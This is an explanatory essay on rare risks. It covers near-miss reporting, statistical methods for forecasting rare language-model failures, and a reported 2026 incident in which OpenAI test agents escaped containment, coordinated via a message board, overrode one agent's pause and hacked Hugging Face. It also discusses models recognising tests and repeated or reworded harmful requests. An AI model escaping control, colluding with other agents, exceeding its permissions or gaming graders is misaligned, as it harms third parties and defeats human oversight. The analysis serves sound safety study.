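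Successful prevention can also weaken public support for continuing it. Hertwig and Wulff point out that vaccination has worked so well that few people in recent generations have seen measles. Some may conclude that vaccination should continue, and others that measles was never much of a threat. In the first half of 2019, 182 countries recorded 364,808 measles cases, the highest number since 2006.

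### What helps people stay careful

Aviation has gone furthest in treating near misses as warnings. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United told its own pilots about the incident, but the TWA crew did not know about it.

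The US government responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly. This gives them a reason to disclose mistakes they would otherwise hide.

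Flying has become much safer since then, but it's hard to say how much the reports helped, because airlines also installed devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) found that between 1990 and 2007, US airlines became safer after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without clear signs of danger.

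Reporting systems also miss some of the evidence. At a National Academies workshop, Tjerk van der Schaaf of Eindhoven University of Technology explained why many types of near miss can go unreported. People can report a near miss only if they recognise it, and according to AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, safety professionals are almost the only people who routinely see near misses as warnings before an accident happens.

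The way people describe a near miss can change how others respond. Tinsley and colleagues found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened can lead them to take less risk. After a storm, for instance, officials could report that the water stopped four inches below the top of the levee, rather than that the levee held. Dillon-Merrill (2020), in *How near misses*, adds that statistics alone may not persuade people to act, because people who have experienced different near misses interpret the same figures differently.

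According to Hertwig and Wulff, a warning has more influence when people receive it before their first decision than after a series of safe ones, partly because the first choice becomes a habit. They also suggest that simulations could give people safe experience of rare events. Airline pilots already practise for engine failure many times in a simulator, though most will never experience one on a real flight.

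## What does a clean record say about an AI system?

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers usually test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in testing can therefore happen every day after release.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, with a one in a million chance of a harmful output each time. On average, it will produce one harmful output a day. The chance of at least one on any given day is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. Some days will therefore pass without a harmful output, but the chance of a full week without one is less than 1 in 1,000.

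A test of 1,000 queries has only a 0.1 percent chance of catching a fault that occurs once in a million queries. If the test is clean, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 failures in 1,000, which would mean 3,000 harmful outputs a day for a system that answers a million queries a day. Lowering this limit to one in a million would take three million clean queries, and somebody would have to check every answer. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn about rare failures from much smaller tests.

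### Forecasting failures that the test did not show

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, therefore estimate each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it makes the model produce a specified behaviour. If a query has a 1 percent chance of producing a harmful answer, a tester who asks it once will usually see nothing wrong. Asking it 1,000 times will produce about ten harmful answers, which shows that the query is riskier than one that produces none.

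They then rank the queries by risk and focus on the top of the list, because a few queries often account for much of the danger. In a test of 1,000 queries, the ten riskiest range from about the top 1 percent to the top 0.1 percent. A released system that handles 100,000 queries will receive about one from the top 0.001 percent, which the test almost certainly missed.

To estimate how risky that query will be, Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries. According to extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the size of rare floods, the highest scores should fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. They fit a line through the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer queries.

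The straight line means that if we write each probability as a power of ten, such as 10⁻⁴ for one in 10,000, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is two-thirds.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
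| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The tester in this example has probably never seen a harmful answer, yet can forecast that 100,000 queries will include one that produces a harmful answer about once in 60 tries. But the whole forecast depends on ten queries, so a few unusual ones can tilt the line.

Jones and colleagues checked the method by generating 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They treated small random batches as the test and much larger ones as the release. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest query among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the models and batch sizes they tried, 72 percent of forecasts were that close.

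The average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, and confusing one in a trillion with one in a billion may not matter much to a developer.

Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. The straight line underestimated the riskiest query 34 percent of the time, while a bell curve that Jones and colleagues fitted to all the scores did so 72 percent of the time. The scores of the many harmless queries did not predict those of the dangerous ones well.

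Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that directly. A real user could get the same information in many different wordings. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers collected at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would work more than half the time.

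Jones and colleagues also tested the standing instructions that businesses give a model, such as to act as a health assistant. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions and asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one. They acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its behaviour on more open-ended tasks.

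These experiments covered releases at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but generating billions of queries to check it would have cost too much.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues studied what happens when someone repeats the same request many times. They took 313 harmful requests from a standard test set, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, and gave them to five openly available models that had been trained to refuse such requests. They first collected one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word. Then they let the model choose words at random and collected 10,000 answers to each request. A separate language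 model judged whether each answer was harmful.

| Model | Queries with a harmful answer when asked once | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A query counts toward the 74 percent if even one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so the figure doesn't mean that Llama-3.1-8B usually gives harmful answers. Asking each query only once would have turned up harmful answers to just five of the 313 queries, and would have made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe.

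Mistakes by the judge could inflate these figures. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of queries that produced only harmless answers. Its real error rate was probably much lower, because only 18 percent of the queries to Olmo-3-7B had any flagged answer. Even if all of those were false alarms, and the judge made as many mistakes with Llama-3.1-8B, about 68 percent of Llama's queries would still have produced a harmful answer.

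Asking every query 10,000 times is too slow for routine use, but *importance sampling* needs far fewer answers. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal calculations away from refusal. This version often gives harmful answers, and the researchers weight each one according to how likely the original model was to give it. A pollster does something similar when she interviews extra people from a small town, then gives each of them less weight in the national result.

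Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them. Each then counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer, so the estimated risk is (100 × 1/2,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. A tester who took 500 answers from the original model instead would have a 95 percent chance of seeing no harmful ones.

In the experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to get about the same results. But the tester needs access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. The estimate will also tend to be too low if the unsafe version rarely fails in the way the original does. Some of the estimates are as low as five in a trillion, far too low for 10,000 ordinary answers to confirm.

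Small changes in wording greatly affected the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the riskiest rewording, the chance was 28 percent, about two million times higher. Testing only the original question would not have revealed this risk.

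They then used 30 percent of the rewordings to predict the worst risk among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were accurate. This was a fairly easy test because they divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every question in the second group also had a version in the first. Predicting the response to an entirely new kind of request would be harder.

### Training a model to fail predictably

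The straight-line forecast can fail badly when the test did not include the riskiest kind of query. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used toxic messages from real chatbot conversations to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the true value was about 60 times the forecast.

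If a model's behaviour on common queries is unrelated to its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting method, however sophisticated, can predict the rare behaviour from the common behaviour. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model to make its risks easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly divide a large set of queries into a small mock test and a large mock release. They use the mock test to forecast the highest risks in the mock release, measure the error and adjust the model to reduce it.

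A model can become predictable by becoming reliably dangerous. In a trial without protection against this, the squared forecast error fell by almost nine-tenths, but the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11 percent to more than 50 percent. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment that reduces the error by making a query riskier.

They tried this on a small language model that was given a secret password and told never to reveal it. About one query in 300 was an especially strong attack, so a test of 44 queries usually contained none, while a release of 891 queries usually contained at least one. Both the new training and training aimed only at preventing leaks made leaks vastly less likely, but the new training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for the other.

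The results elsewhere were more modest. In a simulated maze with traps, the new method improved the forecast about as much as ordinary training did (by factors of 14 and 15), and it beat ordinary training only after Schwarzer and Niekum added a separate correction to both forecasts. On the toxic messages, their first attempts ruined the models' replies. A gentler version left the replies normal and reduced the error by a factor of about three. They trained no model with more than 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so it's unclear how well the method would work on the leading commercial systems.

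A model might also learn to score well without becoming safer. The risk score in the password game measured only the start of a reply, so a model could have lowered its score by leaking the password later. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum collected 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 of its replies, including 170 that looked safe at first, while the trained version leaked it in none.

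### When test results stop being a guide

The best evidence about the limits of such tests comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task step by step on a computer. The agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes conditions that a longer record of ordinary tests would probably not have covered.

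**Unusual use.** The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the break-in. The agents mainly responsible had also used an exceptional amount of computing for their reasoning. Thousands of well-behaved runs on solvable tasks would have been weak evidence about how an agent behaves when it keeps trying tasks it can't solve.

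People who want to misuse a model add to the problem, because they look for whatever the tests left out. Jones and colleagues did not study this and assumed that queries in the test and after release come from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum tested a mismatch by basing the forecast on only the mildest attempts to extract the password, and the forecast's squared error more than quadrupled. Training with examples of the harsher attempts largely solved this, but a developer can't do that for attacks nobody has thought of.

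**Test recognition.** In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. A language model that learned to do the same would have a misleadingly clean record. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 100 uses, but recognises 99 percent of tests and behaves well in them. It would fail to recognise only about 30 of 3,000 tests, so there is a 74 percent chance that all 3,000 will be clean. The rule of three would then put the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour at 0.1 percent, a tenth of the true rate.

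The agents in July adapted to what they believed about the test. Once they were online, some of them read its published paper and code and concluded that the grader would check how they had found the answer as well as whether it was correct. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the right answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not actually check how they had found it.

In this incident, reasoning about the test made the agents behave worse, so a test can also exaggerate how badly a model would behave elsewhere. A model that can work out what a grader will reward has one of the abilities it would need to hide a fault, though the incident doesn't show that these agents would have hidden one. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable model might also produce harmful answers that the judge fails to detect.

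Jones and colleagues calculate the combined risk of many queries by multiplying the chances that each one passes safely, which assumes that one failure doesn't cause others. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each have a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of a test. About one will escape if they work separately, but all 1,000 might if the first one out tells the rest how. The chance that none escapes is the same in both cases, so a record of how often single copies escape doesn't show which case applies.

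An agent that would stop when tested alone may not stop in a group. In July, agents with separate tasks left messages for one another, shared ways to get online and divided up the work. One recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another then posted an order to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline.

**New models.** A new research model that OpenAI had not released carried out most of the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an existing OpenAI model of comparable scale, played a smaller part, so its record would have been a poor guide to the new one. A model's record can go out of date even during training. In one training run that contributed to the new model, agents increasingly probed the computer systems around them, and the training process sometimes rewarded them for it.

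The older experiments also suggest that similar models can differ greatly in their rare failures. Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B are close in size, but when queries were asked repeatedly, Llama gave harmful answers to four times as many of them as Olmo did. Schwarzer and Niekum's gentler training took only 200 steps and barely changed how the model began its replies to ordinary messages, yet it changed the pattern of the model's rarest failures. They meant to improve that pattern, but an equally small update could presumably make it worse without anyone noticing in normal use.

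### How long did the 2026 incidents go unnoticed?

OpenAI's agents had been getting around their restrictions for two months before they reached Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's account and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left the first message for other agents | |
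| May 26 | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw messages and forbidden internet access in late May |
| June 26 | Gained administrator access to an internal software store | A security alert on June 27 led staff to the message board, but they let the test continue |
| July 4 to 8 | Overloaded the store, then got back online on the day OpenAI finished rebuilding it | Security staff opened an incident on July 5 and later restarted the tests |
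| July 9 to 13 | Entered systems belonging to Hugging Face and to a customer of Modal, a cloud company | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 |
| July 19 | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert that day led OpenAI to connect its agents to Hugging Face on July 20 |

OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on July 21, eight weeks after an agent first reached the internet. It did not reveal the message board until a conference talk on August 5, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Anyone tallying incidents each month from public reports would have marked both May and June as clean.

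People inside OpenAI knew more, but the information did not reach everyone who needed it. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board. They fixed the weaknesses they could see, which happened to erase the board, but the agents built a new one by July 8.

Other companies then found similar cases. Anthropic said on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public apparently did not learn of the earliest breach for at least three months. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported more unauthorised actions on August 5 by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta also said its models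 had hacked real systems during testing. On September 10, Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported a fourth case at Anthropic.

These disclosures came close together, but the incidents may not have, because companies had a reason to search their old records after the Hugging Face incident. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. These were not necessarily all break-ins, so the figure is a better measure of how much was left to check than of how often agents had escaped.

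On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the attacks. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested these claims, and losing control of an agent doesn't mean it successfully attacked anyone. If both figures are right, anyone relying on the public reports would have underestimated how often OpenAI lost control of its agents by a factor of about three.

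OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That complaint may be fair, but if other labs have the same problem, a company with few public incidents may simply have looked less carefully or disclosed less. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

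Outside researchers have checked only part of the record. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. The public still depends largely on OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings in May and June.

A tally of escaped agents also leaves out harm in ordinary conversations. In October, eight states sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. A developer may have trouble counting such cases because a harmful conversation doesn't set off a security alarm.

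### Were these incidents Black Swans?

The incidents companies have disclosed so far lacked the extreme impact that Taleb's definition requires. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared connected to the tests. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and could read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials, on OpenAI's systems. They were mostly looking for answers to a test. With the same access and a more destructive goal, they could easily have done far more damage, so the break-in at Hugging Face was also a near miss for a larger disaster.

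It is harder to judge whether anyone should have foreseen the attack. California calls it "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026), while OpenAI called it unprecedented. Each side has an interest in its own description, and both made their judgements after the event. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

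The evidence from before the attack mostly supports California. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents offline and apart, so it had thought about both dangers. It was testing hacking ability with weaker safeguards than its public products had. Its staff saw forbidden internet access in May and found the message board in June. To judge the June 27 decision fairly, we would also need to know how many similar alerts had come to nothing. Yudkowsky raises this objection to hindsight about the Challenger disaster. But NASA's engineers had to argue from damaged parts that a joint might one day fail, whereas OpenAI's staff had already seen the agents get past their restrictions.

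The attack seems to have been a foreseen kind of failure in a form few people expected. An agent breaking out of a test was a familiar worry. It was much stranger that a crowd of agents organised itself, shared stolen credentials and attacked another company for answers the grader did not require. The attack may have come as a complete surprise to the people who handled the outage in early July, who did not know about the message board.

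California's complaint describes another escape, which would be much harder to call a surprise. On September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent got out during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, whereas the message board had taken weeks to detect, but the run did not stop automatically. It continued for another two hours before a person intervened.

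## Can forecasters put a probability on an AI catastrophe?

The agents that escaped in 2026 did limited damage, so we couldn't use even a complete count of their escapes to estimate how likely AI is to kill millions of people. Researchers have instead asked AI experts and people with good forecasting records. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 range from almost zero to more than 10 percent. A forecaster can be badly wrong about rare disasters and still have an excellent record, so we can't settle the disagreement by trusting whoever has been right most often.

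### Scoring forecasts of rare events

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives rain a 70 percent chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 1 percent. A forecaster who answers 1 percent has an expected score of 0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0099, while one who calls the event impossible has an expected score of 0.01 × 1² + 0.99 × 0² = 0.01, which is only 0.0001 worse. In general, a wrong probability worsens the expected score by the square of the error. Saying 60 percent when the true chance is 50 percent worsens it by 0.01, 100 times as much as ruling out the rare disaster. A forecaster could therefore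 dismiss every such disaster and still outscore a more careful rival by predicting elections slightly better.

The *logarithmic score* is harsher. Its penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so anyone who calls an event impossible gets an infinite penalty if it occurs. But it penalizes overestimates of rare risks only slightly. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take about 100 million forecasts from each to be 95 percent sure that the first came out ahead on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that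 nobody can detect a habit of overestimating tail risks.

This conclusion is too strong. Their figures are so high partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests that 100,000 questions would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question were about an event with less than a 1 percent chance. The rule of three gives a simpler check. If a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, those forecasts were probably too high. This check would catch someone who says 1 percent when the true chance is one in a million. But telling one in 10,000 from one in a million would take about 30,000 questions, and a forecaster who passed such a test on floods and coups might still know nothing about AI.

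### Taleb against the forecasters

Taleb's more basic objection is that even a correct probability can be the wrong thing to know. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) retells a story from *Fooled by Randomness* about a trader who predicts that the market will rise but bets that it will fall. The trader is being consistent if, for example, the market has a 90 percent chance of rising 1 percent and a 10 percent chance of falling 20 percent. A rise is the right forecast, but a bet on a fall gains an average of 1.1 percent.

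Many forecasting questions ask only whether a loss will pass some threshold. The expected loss from events beyond the threshold has two parts:

threshold × chance of passing it + the average extra loss beyond it

The second part is also an average over all outcomes, with zero counted whenever the loss stays below the threshold. At high thresholds, the extra loss becomes a small part of the total if the tail is thin, but it can be most of the total if the tail is fat. In the earlier example of Pareto losses with an exponent of 1.1, 0.63 percent of losses exceed 100. Multiplying that chance by 100 gives 0.63, but losses above 100 add about 6.9 to the average, 11 times as much.

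The probability and the expected loss can even move in opposite directions. Suppose a treaty halves the yearly chance of a war that kills more than a million people, from 2 to 1 percent, while new weapons raise the average death toll of such a war from 2 million to 20 million. A forecaster who answers the yes-or-no question perfectly will report that the probability has halved, although expected deaths have risen from 40,000 to 200,000 a year.

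*The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) adds that small errors in a probability can hide enormous errors in the size of an event. Cirillo and Taleb estimated a tail exponent of 0.63 for wars. With a tail that fat, if a forecaster's probabilities are off by a factor of ten, their estimate of the size of war that has, say, a 1 percent chance will be off by a factor of about 39. Taleb and his co-authors therefore want decision-makers to study the whole shape of the tail, and they see no benefit in forecasting tournaments.

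Their target was Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who coined the term "superforecasters" for people with exceptional records in such tournaments. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply that the tournaments were never meant to measure tail probabilities. US intelligence agencies sponsored the tournaments to improve their analysts' judgement, and the question writers chose events they thought had a 10 to 90 percent chance of happening, such as the collapse of the Assad regime in 2013. On more than 400 questions over four years, Tetlock's team had average Brier scores, a measure of forecasting error, 25 to 70 percent lower than its competitors, who included intelligence analysts with access to secret information.

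Tetlock and his co-authors think that better forecasts and more concern about disasters can work together. In their hypothetical but roughly realistic example, a warning system run by superforecasters that catches half of all real threats would also raise false alarms in 16 percent of harmless cases, compared with 31 percent for one run by ordinary forecasters. Catching 84 percent of threats would raise those rates to 50 and 67 percent respectively. Better forecasting means fewer false alarms for the same share of threats caught, but a government still has to decide how many false alarms to accept, and Taleb's warnings are a reason to accept more.

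They also concede that the benefits of their training will probably fall towards zero as events become rarer, and they say nobody knows how quickly.

Taleb and Tetlock disagree about what they once wrote together. *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) distinguished yes-or-no bets from exposures whose size varies. Tetlock now cites it as recognising that the two approaches are complementary, while Taleb says it claimed the exact opposite. Each side also picks an example that suits its case. Taleb's group asks what difference it would make to raise the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 percent. Tetlock's group asks what a prudent president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if the chance of a pandemic had gone from 1 to 10 percent.

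Taleb is right that a probability alone doesn't give the expected loss, but his group is wrong to say that skill at predicting the probability provides no information about that loss. If the shape of the tail stays the same, doubling the probability doubles the expected loss. Asking forecasters about several thresholds, such as a thousand, a million and a billion deaths, begins to reveal the shape. Taleb points out that matching an open-ended loss exactly would take an infinite series of bets, but a planner rarely needs an exact match.

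His objection is also weakest for human extinction, because extinction means everyone dies, so a yes-or-no question fully captures the number of deaths. The main problem with extinction forecasts is that nobody has a record of getting them right.

Taleb's call for precaution depends on probabilities. He limits it to threats that could spread through a whole system and have fat tails, but there may be more such threats than a government can guard against. Tetlock and colleagues argue that choosing among them requires at least a rough judgement of which are likelier. Otherwise, anyone with a frightening enough story could block a technology such as genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider.

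### The persuasion tournament

The most ambitious attempt to get numbers for such threats ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various subjects worked through four stages to forecast risks to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for persuasive explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can score forecasts about 2100 or extinction any time soon, so on the long-range questions the institute rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

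Narayanan and Kapoor give these estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the group was below | 0.25% | Close to 0% |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| A quarter of the group was above | 12% | 1% |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts gave a median probability of 12 percent to a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, while superforecasters gave a median of 2.13 percent.

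Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. According to the tournament's report, few participants changed their minds, even the most active ones, though they could earn money by persuading others. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were worried about it, to find out why they disagreed. Many of the disagreements came from broad differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

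Such answers can also depend on the format of the question. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered with a percentage, and about 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X".

### Were the accurate forecasters more worried?

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters especially. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

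But they overestimated progress in green technology. In 2024, machines removed about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group would have done better by assuming either that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

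The institute had hoped to use near-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were about extinction. It could easily have missed a real link, because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and such questions barely separate good forecasters from bad ones.

The mistakes about AI are more informative. Superforecasters who thought extinction unlikely because AI would improve slowly now have a reason to raise their estimates of the risk, but a mathematics contest gives those who expected powerful AI to remain under control little reason to change theirs.

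The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a larger panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. They also expected that by the end of 2026, the best AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. A version of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed in May.

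The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's newest published estimates of catastrophe, from a survey in May and June 2026. The table shows the median expert's estimate of the chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| By the end of | If AI progress is slow until 2030 | If AI progress is rapid until 2030 |
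|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. If these were the only two scenarios and the rapid one had a one in four chance, the overall risk by 2100 would be about 4 percent (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%). We can't tell from these figures whether experts have become less worried since 2022, because the panel is different and the new question is conditional on a scenario.

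The panel also considered a smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by 2050, the median superforecaster gave it 70 percent, and the public gave it 35 percent. People will be able to score these forecasts within a few decades. But Taleb's objection still fully applies, because an accident that killed 50 people and one that killed 50 million would both count as a yes.

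### Building a number from scenarios

A forecaster who gives an AI catastrophe a 3 percent chance may have no particular disaster in mind. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters then estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The writers learn from the underwriters' questions, and the process repeats.

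They take as their model an exercise that the US government already sets for insurers. In one scenario, a car bomb goes off at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, spreading 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137 on a light wind from the southwest. Each insurer has to find out how many of its customers are downwind and estimate its losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers, even though nothing like this has ever happened there.

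For AI, underwriters would estimate both how often a type of event happens and how much it costs. If they thought one type of disaster had a 1 in 500 chance each year and would cost $50 billion, it would add $100 million to the expected yearly loss. Another with a 1 in 200 chance and a cost of $4 billion would add $20 million. An analyst who looked only at past AI disasters of these types would have put both at zero. Carpenter and colleagues call this reliance on past experience the "Lucretius problem". They also expect the method to calm some fears, because underwriters would give little weight to frightening but incoherent scenarios.

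They admit that it can't remove what they call deep ambiguity. A probability needs a defined event, and nobody has imagined some of the ways AI could cause a disaster. However many scenarios the writers produce, the total probability leaves out the unimagined ones, and nobody knows how likely those are.

Another limitation of the Atlanta example is that the government specifies the bombing and asks insurers only what it would cost, not how likely it is. For AI, likelihood is much harder to estimate than cost. The details that help insurers estimate losses also make the exact scenario extremely unlikely, since a real bomb could go off in any city on any day. An underwriter would have to judge the chance that any attack of this kind happens, and a vivid scenario may make such attacks seem more likely than they are.

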